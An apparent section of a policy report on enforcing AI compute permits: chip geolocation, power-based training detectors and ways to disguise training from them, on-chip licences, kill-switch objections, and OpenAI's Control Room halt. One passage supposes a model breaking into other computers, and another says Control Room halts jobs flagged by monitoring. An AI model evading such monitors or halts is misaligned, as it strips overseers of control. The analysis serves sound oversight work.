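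A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one shows very little, because anybody can add a delay. A regulator should treat repeated slow replies as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation. Private cables can make replies faster by avoiding detours, but their signals can't exceed the speed of light in fibre. Radio or laser links can, since their signals travel about 300 km per millisecond in air or a vacuum. Using that higher speed in the calculation would close the loophole, but it would widen the Tokyo circle to 1,400 km, just far enough to include Shanghai. IAPS thinks this stricter limit might fail to clear compliant chips more than half the time.

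Someone could also cheat by having another machine answer from a permitted place. This should fail as long as the secret key stays inside the right chip, but somebody with physical access and enough money might extract it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) adds another check by tying the reply to the pattern of tiny delays inside each chip, which a substitute machine did not reproduce. In its tests, network timing placed one older Nvidia chip within 270 km of its declared site and a newer one within 44 km. These results apply to cooperative operators.

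Accuracy of 44 km is enough to check that a chip hasn't left the country, but a regulator enforcing a domestic permit often needs to know which building the chip is in. An operator could move 5,000 chips from a licensed site to an unlicensed one across town, and the measured timing might hardly change. One remedy would be to put a sealed landmark server inside every licensed building, because the measurement is much more precise at short range. Inspectors would then have to check that nobody had moved the server along with the chips.

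Timing also works only after an operator has connected the chip to a network, so it can't locate a chip still in its crate. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters investigation described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices are useful for suspicious orders but are hardly a practical way to follow every chip.

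### The dispute over feasibility

Chip companies and some members of Congress disagree about whether any of this would work on a large scale. They are arguing about the Chip Security Act, a pending bill on tracking exported chips, but a domestic registry would depend on the same technology. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

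Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's own representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

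Foster's account is second-hand, but other evidence supports it. Independent experts told Reuters before the bill's introduction in 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have since demonstrated timing checks on H100s. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, quotes Nvidia as calling software for this purpose "technically feasible to develop". In December 2025, Nvidia also announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in.

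The trade group has a point about testing, because showing that one chip can answer a message is much easier than running a system for millions of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it. CAIS Action Fund replies that the industry is asking for proof at global scale while opposing the deployment that would provide it. A trial on a few hundred thousand chips would be a sensible compromise. CSET suggests something similar, in which companies would first choose their own methods and the Bureau would later decide whether to mandate one.

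Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. IAPS first estimated a cost of less than $1 million over several years, assuming a few dozen servers. Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher annual figure is less than 1% of the cost of a cluster of 30,000 H100s. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and is more concerned that people have paid too little attention to the method's weaknesses.

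A more basic objection is that a chip's location may not tell the regulator much. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The location would be the same in both cases, so the regulator has to know who is renting the chip to tell them apart.

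### Know-your-customer checks

A know-your-customer check for cloud computing would work much like the one at a bank. The cloud company would record the customer's legal name, owners, directors and intended use of the chips, then compare the names with official blacklists. It could also check whether the customer's business plausibly needs that much computing, and follow up by phone if, for example, a small biology laboratory suddenly wanted 20,000 chips.

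These checks mostly catch careless customers. CNAS notes that anyone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. A patient evader could also buy a real company whose business explains the order. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of business cross-checks as low when used alone.

Measuring how much computing the customer uses is more robust. The cloud company could work out from its billing records that a customer that ran 10,000 H100s at 40% of their peak for 90 days had used about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold of 10^25 for models. If the customer divided the work equally among four cloud companies under different names, each company would see less than the threshold. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want providers to share information about large customers, as American banks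 may do when they suspect fraud. Even then, the total could come from either one huge training run or three months of answering users' questions.

### Telling training from inference

A cloud company can learn something about the work on its chips without reading the customer's code or data. Training repeats a cycle in which the model processes some data, calculates how to improve and then updates its weights. The speed at which the chip can move data in memory limits the update, so power use dips briefly during that step. Inference doesn't update the weights, so it doesn't produce this dip.

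The chips already report their own power use, temperature and data traffic. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes a detector that used these readings to identify training with about 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, but it caught only 43% of training under the most effective disguise. The readings also pass through software on the machine, so whoever controls that software can forge them. Forgery is a bigger concern when a developer reports on its own cluster than when a cloud company checks a customer.

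An outside sensor removes that weakness. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector needed five seconds of current to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

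They then tried to hide the training in four ways, such as slowing it down or mixing it with real inference. The detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even with no examples of that disguise in its training data. The fourth spread LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model, thinly among ordinary inference. The detector caught this disguise much less reliably (95% confidence interval: 48% to 88%) until the researchers added a rule that looked specifically for the dip, which brought detection back to at least 98%.

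The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a three-month training run would take roughly four to ten months. LoRA is mainly for adjusting a finished model, so a developer could hardly use it to train a new frontier model from scratch. The method therefore looks more promising for large training runs than the worst result suggests, provided it works on a whole cluster.

A detector of this kind has to anticipate how people will cheat. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current drawn by a chip doing its declared work and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, this method caught at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden among inference, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in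 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That is an excellent result for one chip, but if every chip in a cluster of 10,000 produced false alarms at the same rate, the regulator would get more than 1,100 an hour. It could react only when hundreds of chips raised an alarm together, as they should during a big training run. A one-chip test can't show how well this would work.

The comparison also depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm level, the monitor completely stopped detecting one kind of hidden training. It showed no error, and a trial with ordinary training would not have exposed the fault, because the monitor still detected ordinary training. An inspector would have to supervise the recording closely, preferably with software the regulator supplied.

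Reinforcement learning could be a bigger problem. Both experiments with current probes used conventional training and fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, some chips may only produce trial answers, and probe readings from those chips would look like readings from any other inference. A regulator would have to find the smaller group of chips that updates the weights, or trace the traffic between the two groups.

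Measuring a whole building's power use at its grid connection would be much simpler. Training tends to draw steady power for weeks, while the power used for inference rises and falls with demand. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector based on this difference, but tests it on simulated data because no real data were available. In practice, a mix of customers or a large battery could blur the pattern.

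Chips could also keep secure logs of their own activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that such logs would provide the most information, but it also lists unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges. Owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

For now, a regulator could reasonably use these methods to decide where to send an inspector. It could also combine them with the registry to get a rough total in FLOP from the number of chips that appear to be training and the length of the run.

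### Privacy and security costs

A government that knew which companies were training models, when and on how many chips would have information that those companies' competitors would pay for. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that careless monitoring could expose trade secrets, and that governments could use monitoring to expand surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. The risk is larger if the threshold is low, because the records might then include customers such as universities, newspapers and political groups.

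Location checks can be designed not to reveal a chip's exact position. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes chips that could work out their position and prove only that they were in a permitted area. If a server estimated a chip's distance from its reply times, the chip could also delay its replies so that the server learned just enough to confirm the region. These options suit export rules better than a site permit, for which the regulator needs the address anyway.

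Nvidia objects to hidden access of any kind, and said in a statement reported by the Taipei Times (2025) that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". The usual cautionary example is the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that let officials read private messages. CAIS Action Fund answers that location software would be open to inspection, would run under the owner's control and could not read data or switch off a chip. That is a good answer for a simple timing check, but it would not cover a system that could also disable chips.

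Power probes raise a more serious privacy problem. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover parts of a model's design and its weights. A government probe installed to detect training could therefore help someone steal the model. Sampling the signal less often might reduce this risk with little harm to detection, since the detector's performance barely changed when Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256. They did not test whether the lower rate would prevent theft.

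A thief could use a complete copy of the registry to find valuable chips, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to choose which buildings to infiltrate or, in a war, to bomb. The addresses of the biggest data centres are already public, so keeping the registry secret would protect them only slightly. A permit system would add more sensitive records, such as which developer's weights are in which building and how the operator guards them.

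An agency could keep those records apart from the list of serial numbers, and leave the detailed rack maps at the site for inspectors to read. It would also have to decide how many outsiders to trust. McKernon and colleagues propose a model registry that governments would keep confidential and run with minimal outsourcing. CSET prefers a certified third party to run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That arrangement might be fairer to chip companies, but it would give an attacker another organisation to break into.

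## Permits enforced by the chip itself

A registry or a current probe can show a regulator that an operator is breaking the terms of its permit, but somebody still has to stop the chips. With an on-chip licence, the chip itself would halt or slow down when its digital key from the regulator expired. Researchers also call this offline licensing, because the chip can check the key without contacting the regulator. Van Beek's plan for continuous licensing depends on something like it.

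### How an on-chip licence works

The method relies on digital signatures, as the timing checks do, but here the regulator signs the licence with its secret key and the chip checks the signature. The chip holds the regulator's public key, which can confirm a signature but can't produce one, so an owner who reads the key from the chip can't use it to forge a licence.

The licence itself is a small file, and the process has five steps:

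1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number and asks for approval.
2. The regulator writes a file containing that number, an amount of work and a serial number for the licence, then signs it.
3. The owner loads the file. The chip checks the signature and its own number, and checks that the serial number is higher than on any licence it has used before.
4. The chip records the licence as used, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
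5. The meter counts down. At zero, the chip stops or slows until the owner loads another licence.

The two numbers prevent simple frauds. The chip's number stops an owner from loading one licence onto 10,000 chips, and the serial number stops the owner from loading the same licence again every month.

Suppose a licence allows 10^21 FLOP, and the chip is an H100 running at 40% of its peak, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The licence lasts

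10^21 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days. A cluster of 30,000 such chips would use 30,000 licences in that time and do 3 × 10^25 FLOP of work. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need a first batch of licences and three renewals, and the regulator could prevent the run from finishing by withholding any of them.

It couldn't stop the run quickly, though, because chips with fresh licences would keep working for 29 days. If each chip could also store a spare licence, to protect the operator from a late renewal, the delay could reach 58 days. Much smaller licences would shorten the delay. A licence for 10^18 FLOP would last 42 minutes, but the regulator would have to issue 12 a second to keep that one cluster running.

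The licence also limits only the amount of work, so the regulator would have to judge the purpose from the owner's application.

### Petrie's firmware design

An early detailed proposal, Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024), would have put the licence check into firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Manufacturers can update firmware on chips they have already sold. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that chips could be using it within a year. These were rough guesses, because chip companies don't publish the internal details of their chips.

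Petrie's licences count clock cycles instead of FLOP. A clock cycle is one tick of the timer that paces the chip, and every AI chip can count these ticks. Petrie's example is a licence for 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on an H100 running at a typical 1.7 billion cycles a second. Like a bill for chip-hours, the count is a good measure of how long a chip has been in use but a poorer measure of training.

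The design needs three hardware features:

- firmware verification, so that the chip runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed;
- rollback protection, so that the owner can't go back to an older version without the licence check;
- secure non-volatile memory, which keeps a record of used licences when the power is off and which the owner can't easily change.

Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three, but they don't specify how much secure memory is free. Petrie guesses tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence permanently used up one bit, a chip with 100 free bits could accept 100 licences in its lifetime, enough for less than two years with weekly licences or almost eight years with 29-day ones. The shortage of memory favours long licences, but these let a chip run for longer after the regulator stops renewing them. Restarts use up licences faster, because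 a chip in Petrie's basic design loses its unused allowance when it powers down. In Petrie's alternative, the chip requests fresh approval each time it starts, which saves memory but requires a prompt reply from the regulator.

Petrie concedes that physical attack is a weakness. Someone with the chip and the right equipment might interfere with the meter or with the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie expects such attacks to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This is a fairly good answer for a cluster permit, since unlocking a dozen chips does not give an evader a large cluster.

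Flaws in the firmware are more worrying because one flaw could unlock every chip that runs the same version. The chipmaker could issue a corrected version, but a cheating owner wouldn't install it. Petrie recommends outside testing before release and rewards for researchers who report flaws privately. Anyone who stole the regulator's secret key could also forge licences for any number of chips, so Petrie suggests that several regulators might have to sign each licence. The chipmaker could deliver the licences but shouldn't decide who gets them, because it has a commercial interest in the decision.

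### What to count and what to switch off

In a 2025 review that grew out of a workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers, O'Gara and colleagues divide a licensing system into licences, meters and throttles. A meter could track time, energy, arithmetic or the data a chip moves. A throttle could shut the whole chip down or restrict one of its abilities.

Restricting the links between chips could suit a cluster permit, because a large training run depends on fast links and a laboratory with one chip doesn't. An expired licence could leave each chip working normally by itself but unable to join a cluster. This would hinder the largest training runs, but probably less each year. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, although those models are far smaller than frontier ones.

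Slowing the whole chip avoids that problem. Under a scheme in a RAND Corporation report that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip would run at 1% of its normal performance. A cluster of 30,000 H100s would do the work of 300, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 26 years instead of a little over three months. The operator could still run small jobs while sorting out its licence.

Chip companies already sell licences that unlock certain functions of a processor. O'Gara and colleagues mention Intel On Demand, which shows that a manufacturer can tie a chip's abilities to a digital licence in a commercial product. It is weaker evidence about security, since an Intel customer who cheats avoids only a fee, while a developer that evades a permit might gain a lead over its rivals. A permit licence also has to withstand tampering by the user, who has physical access to the chip. O'Gara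 and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly protected users from snooping and theft by others.

### Operating licences tied to an audit

A more ambitious design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor". Breaking into the enclosure would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

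Guarantee processors could also exchange signed records of how many FLOP each chip had contributed to a result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains that the system could then add up the compute used in a training run across a whole cluster, which Petrie's firmware can't do. An operating licence could therefore apply to a particular activity. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a developer could do smaller runs freely, but its chips would stop a larger run at the limit unless the authority had signed a licence for it. The authority could refuse to sign until the developer had passed an audit. The chips would then be enforcing a model permit, and its effectiveness would depend on the quality of the audit.

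The licence has to expire because the owner controls every cable into the building and could block a message telling the chips to stop. Blocking messages wouldn't help the owner obtain a renewal, so expiry is the only reliable remote off-switch, according to the paper.

A chip might still do some computing after its licence lapsed. The paper proposes baseline rules, which it compares to a bill of rights, that would allow some kinds of computing whatever the authority decides. For example, chips might always be allowed to work in small clusters, or to run a popular model that officials had approved together with its safeguards. Most chips used only to answer users' questions could then work without an operating licence, and mainly developers would have to apply for one.

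The drawback is that the authority can't reliably correct rules that it can't take away. A loophole might last as long as the chips, and an approved model might turn out to be dangerous after a few years of use. A developer could also train several smaller models separately, each in a run below the limit, and combine them into one system. The guarantee processors would have no simple way to detect this. The paper suggests that developers should also report basic facts about their runs, so that officials can look for suspicious groups of similar ones.

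### How ready the technology is

In April 2026 Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a four-point scale. These are separate from the twenty inference controls mentioned earlier. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. Ratings for the mechanisms most relevant to licensing vary widely.

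| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
| --- | --- |
| Compute licensing through reports to a regulator | Currently deployable |
| Cloud companies refusing service to a customer | Currently deployable |
| Licence checks using chips' existing security features | Near-term |
| Licence checks that could resist a hostile government | Requires R&D |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Operating licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
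| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Disabling or slowing chips remotely | Requires R&D, and politically speculative |
| Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

The top rating is a little too high for licensing, because neither of Ansari's examples, the EU's AI Act and President Biden's revoked order, required a permit. Governments can clearly handle that kind of paperwork today, but the rating is not evidence that a chip can enforce it.

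Petrie's firmware fits best in the near-term row. It seems much closer to ready than the sealed designs because it requires less of the hardware and leaves more risk in place. For full on-chip metering, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four years for the new chips to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, enough of the chips would therefore be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

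Space on the chip is not the main obstacle. Ansari describes another of Petrie's designs, which scatters thousands of small locks across the chip, each controlling circuits that the chip needs. Each lock would take about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects that protecting the locks against physical attack would make them larger. Nobody has published an estimate of how much FlexHEG's guarantee processor would slow the AI chip.

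How strong the lock has to be depends on who wants to break it. Ansari distinguishes commercial companies, well-funded groups outside government, and states with specialised laboratories. Against the first two, a lock only has to make cheating cost more than complying. Against a state, Ansari would settle for one that shows inspectors evidence of tampering.

A domestic permit would mostly apply to commercial companies. A cloud provider with a $1.5 billion cluster, named directors and regular inspections is unlikely to have its staff modify thousands of chips by hand. Ansari thinks that signed firmware and similar features, which high-end chips already have in some form, could in principle be enough to enforce a permit on such companies. But the ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and nobody has tested a licensing system on a large cluster whose owner was trying to defeat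 it.

### The kill-switch objection

Many people who understand these designs oppose building them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers chips that would examine their own computations for malicious use. Ball grants that this would help developers of open-weight models, who can't monitor their users, but calls the mechanism at least "a government-mandated security vulnerability" and at worst a way for the government to watch all AI computing on those chips. Ball cites the precedent of the Chinese infiltration of American phone networks, which exploited access that a wiretapping law had required. Ball also expects such controls to push some users towards an underground market.

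Nvidia made a similar case in August 2025, when it was under pressure from two governments. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* notes that the newly introduced Chip Security Act could allow remote kill switches. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a hardwired switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. It compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia had a commercial reason to be emphatic, since Chinese customers might not buy chips that Washington could turn off, but the security argument doesn't depend on its motives.

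Ball's wiretap comparison fits some designs better than others. A chip that inspects its owner's work and reports to the government would be very like a tapped phone line. A simple licence need only tell the regulator that the owner of a certain chip wants another month's allowance, without revealing anything about the work. FlexHEG is more exposed to the objection because its guarantee processor has access to everything that enters or leaves the chip. Its designers propose to publish the whole design so that anyone can check it, and to let the device prove that a rule has been kept without revealing the details.

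Publication also addresses Nvidia's complaint about secret access, but not the one about user control, because users can't switch off a compulsory permit.

The danger of a hostile shutdown depends on how the switch works. If chips obeyed a remote "off" command, anyone who stole the right key could stop them all at once. If chips instead needed regular licence renewals, a thief with the regulator's key could forge licences, which would ruin the permit system but leave lawful chips running. To shut those chips down, an attacker would have to stop the regulator from issuing licences until the existing ones expired. Most operators would have days or weeks to react if licences lasted 29 days and renewals were staggered, but almost no time if licences lasted 42 minutes. A firmware mistake could also halt thousands of chips without any attacker.

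NVIDIA lists CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems among the machines that use its chips. A licensing law could leave those out by covering only high-end data-centre AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that these made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2023. But a hospital that rents AI from a cloud company would still lose the service if that company's licences lapsed.

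Officials could also misuse the power, for example by delaying renewals for a company they disliked. FlexHEG's designers suggest sharing control among several governments, but the effect depends on how many of them must sign a licence. If all must sign, any one of them can block it. If one signature is enough, no single government can shut a company down, but the most lenient one sets the standard. A country acting alone could divide the power between two agencies and would face the same choice. The baseline rules protect owners more directly, because they limit what an owner can lose.

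The objection is therefore strongest against a chip that accepts commands or inspects its owner's work, and much weaker against a meter with month-long licences. But such a meter would also be the slowest version to stop a dangerous run.

### Chips already sold

Even a perfect lock on new chips would not affect the millions already in use. An owner of 30,000 ordinary H100s could still complete a 10^26 FLOP training run about every three months. Unlocked chips might even become more valuable second-hand, at least to the buyers a regulator would most want to stop.

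Petrie's firmware was meant to shorten this gap. A law could require owners to install it. If there were no such law, Petrie suggests that the US government could make the update a condition of easy approval for future chip exports, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. An updated chip could produce a signed statement that it was running the new firmware and couldn't return to the old. Owners of clusters with no internet connection could email their chips' identity numbers.

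All of this requires the owner to cooperate. Large cloud companies would probably install the update because they want more chips, but a regulator can already find and inspect those companies. Someone hiding a few thousand chips in a warehouse has no reason to update them, and the threat of losing a warranty means little once the warranty has expired. Chips without the three security features can't use the design safely.

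A hardware permit could close part of the gap by requiring the update on every suitable chip in a licensed cluster. The registry would show which chips had not produced the signed statement, and inspectors could ask why. The regulator would issue digital licences for the newer chips but would have to rely on inspections and customer checks for the older ones until they wore out.

### A halt run by the operator

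An operator can also use its own software to stop a model, without new chips or a regulator's key. In November 2026 OpenAI described such a system for its research clusters. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system tracks all research jobs in which models produce output, including trial answers generated during reinforcement learning, and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop.

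The mechanism resembles a very short-lived licence. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), the monitoring system sends Control Room the identity number of a suspicious job. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. Stored copies of earlier permissions cause the delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to remove. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests until service returns. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services have separate emergency arrangements.

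At 40% of their peak, 30,000 H100s do about 4 × 10^20 FLOP in 35 seconds. With fresh 29-day licences, they could do 3 × 10^25 FLOP before stopping, about 70,000 times as much. Only the faster method is useful against a model that is breaking into other computers.

Deciding to stop a process can take longer than stopping it. Under rules that OpenAI announced in August, the company halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. At that rate, a job that needs 30,000 chips would need about 6,000 more. A licence meter would add far less overhead, but it would not detect a misbehaving model.

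Control Room's check applies when a job requests output from a model. Reinforcement learning does this constantly, so the halt would cut off its supply of new trial answers. Conventional pretraining, in which a model learns from a fixed store of text, doesn't make such requests, so stopping it would presumably require a different mechanism.

A hardware permit could require every large operator to have a halt like this, along with a telephone number that someone answers at night. Inspectors could test the halt by choosing a job without warning and timing how long it took to stop. A cloud company can already suspend a customer's account, so on a rented cluster it could hold a second switch that the developer couldn't control. These requirements would work on the chips operators have now, including those that can't take Petrie's firmware.

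When the operator carries out a halt, the government has no technical power of its own to stop the chips. OpenAI decides what counts as an emergency and can rewrite the software that carries out the stop. If a company that owned its chips ignored an order, officials would have to cut the power or enter the building. Chips with on-chip licences would stop within a month even if officials could not get in.

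## Granting, refusing and revoking permits

On-chip licences and emergency halts only enforce an earlier decision about who may run a cluster. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill described how officials would make that decision, using the same procedure for the hardware permit as for the three model permits.

### An application under the 2024 bill

A cloud company that wanted to assemble 30,000 chips for a customer's frontier model would submit its plans for checking customers, keeping out hackers and preventing theft, pay a fee and wait for a score. The agency would update its scoring rules at least once a year. According to thezvi, the bill left most of the criteria to the agency and didn't specify the fee. thezvi wanted firm requirements instead of points, because a company could spend heavily on an application without knowing what would get it approved.

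A panel of three officials, chosen at random and helped by private technical evaluators, would have 60 days to decide. It could also attach conditions or ask for revisions. The bill allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the staff to meet the deadline.

Random selection makes it harder for a company to lobby the right official, but it also adds luck. Suppose 60% of the officials would approve a certain borderline application, and the panel decides by majority. The chance of approval is then

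0.6^3 + 3 × 0.6^2 × 0.4 = 0.65,

or 65%. If the company could resubmit the same file to a new panel, its chance of succeeding at least once would rise to 88%. The agency would therefore need a rule against unchanged resubmissions.

Under the bill, a refused applicant could appeal to a permanent board, which could consider the whole case afresh, and then to the courts. thezvi thought this was backwards, arguing that criminal courts allow appeals because their worst mistake is to convict an innocent person, whereas the worst mistake here would be to approve a dangerous model, and the company gets several attempts at approval. The bill also gave a second official the legal standing to challenge an agency head who wasn't cautious enough, a provision that Robins, the volunteer reader, welcomed.

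The criticism of appeals is weaker for hardware permits than for model permits. If an appeal panel wrongly approves a cluster, the agency can still withdraw the permit before anyone uses the cluster to train a dangerous model. A wrong refusal can leave $1.5 billion of chips idle, so allowing an appeal seems fair.

### Private audits in the 2025 bill

The 2025 bill moved most of the examination to private auditors, with a small federal office to review their work. Green-Lowe, then the Center's executive director, described it as a more "Republican-friendly" scheme that relied less on bureaucracy.

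Green-Lowe argues for compulsory audits on the grounds that no law currently requires an evaluation, so developers can restrict what outside evaluators see. Evaluators often get a preview version and little time. An auditor would have more bargaining power if the developer couldn't release its model without a satisfactory audit. However, an auditor that the developer chose and paid would also have a reason to be lenient, so the audit's value would depend heavily on how closely the federal office checked the auditor's work.

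For hardware, the bill set security standards for the largest data centres and required reports from wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter. Green-Lowe called this reporting duty "very modest". It was meant to let the government know who was accumulating chips, so sales would not need approval.

Even the smaller office would be expensive. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, has a budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for the work the government has already given it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the House discussion draft would give CAISI $100 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a larger version with its own secure computing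 would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. None of these figures includes inspecting data centres, so a hardware permit would cost extra.

### Penalties that reward not asking

The 2024 bill made it a felony, with 10 to 25 years in prison, to train a model after the agency had refused a permit. The same penalty applied to anyone who knowingly broke a permit's conditions, lied on an application or ignored an emergency order. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit was only a misdemeanour, with six months to a year.

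thezvi disliked the incentive this creates. A developer that intends to train its model whatever the agency decides is better off not applying. If it applies, it risks a refusal that turns a misdemeanour into a felony, and the application also tells the agency whom to watch.

The lighter penalty has some justification, because the bill's thresholds were vague enough that an honest company might not realise it needed a permit. Congress could make it a felony to knowingly avoid applying and keep the misdemeanour for mistakes. A hardware registry would also help, because a company whose 30,000 chips are already on record can't easily claim that it didn't know about the system.

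The bill was much stricter about the registry. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, a critique by Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, points out that it would have been a crime to buy, give away or transport a single covered chip without the right form. That seems excessive, since one chip is no danger to anybody. A fine would probably be enough for small sales, with criminal penalties for people who hide thousands of chips.

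### Emergency powers

Under the 2024 bill, the President could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and Congress would have to approve anything longer. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, limit access to hardware, seize model weights or halt all frontier development. According to Reason magazine, the agency's head could also seize and destroy hardware, post guards at a site and call on the FBI and federal marshals.

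The agency's head could also act before the President did. Reason said this power would last six months, but Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, replied that it would lapse after two months without the President's approval. Even two months is a long time for one official to be able to close an industry. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act are narrower, since they apply to particular models and the first order expires after 45 days.

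Green-Lowe defends emergency powers because some AI emergencies would unfold over days or weeks, too fast for Congress but slowly enough for officials to act. Without a plan, officials might waste that time arguing about their authority, or overreact and nationalise the whole industry. A government that decided on a halt today would also need several months to hire experts and find out who owned the chips. This is a good argument for preparing lists and procedures, but it doesn't show that the powers have to be as broad as those in the 2024 bill, which included "any other actions" the agency's head thought necessary and consistent with the law.

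A shutdown would also affect people who had done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* makes this point about the AI Kill Switch Act, a current House bill that could add to businesses' fears of losing control of systems they rely on. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill would compensate innocent parties. The Constitution already requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but courts have sometimes made exceptions in genuine emergencies, so an explicit promise of compensation would be useful.

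### Free speech and machines

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a rule that requires government permission before speaking or publishing, and American courts presume such rules are invalid. thezvi dismissed the comment as the kind of objection Cato makes to almost any regulation. The objection still needs an answer, which may differ for hardware and models.

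Computer code can count as speech. In 1999, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco struck down a licence requirement for exporting encryption source code, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. Model weights are less like writing, since people can't read them, and their legal status is unsettled.

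A cluster isn't speech on any ordinary view, but a rule on equipment can still violate the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has dealt with several rules on physical things that people use for speech:

- In 1983 it struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink. The tax exempted the first $100,000 of supplies each year, so only a few large newspapers paid it.
- In 1986 it let New York close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, since the law had nothing to do with books.
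- In 1988 it struck down a city's permit system for newspaper boxes on pavements, because the mayor could refuse a permit for almost any reason. The Court contrasted this with building permits, which officials can rarely use for censorship.

A hardware permit that depended on locks, theft and customer records would be much like a building permit, but if it also scored the applicant's reputation, it would be more like the permits for newspaper boxes. A threshold that covered only a few large AI companies might be compared to the ink tax, although people also use large clusters to forecast the weather and design drugs.

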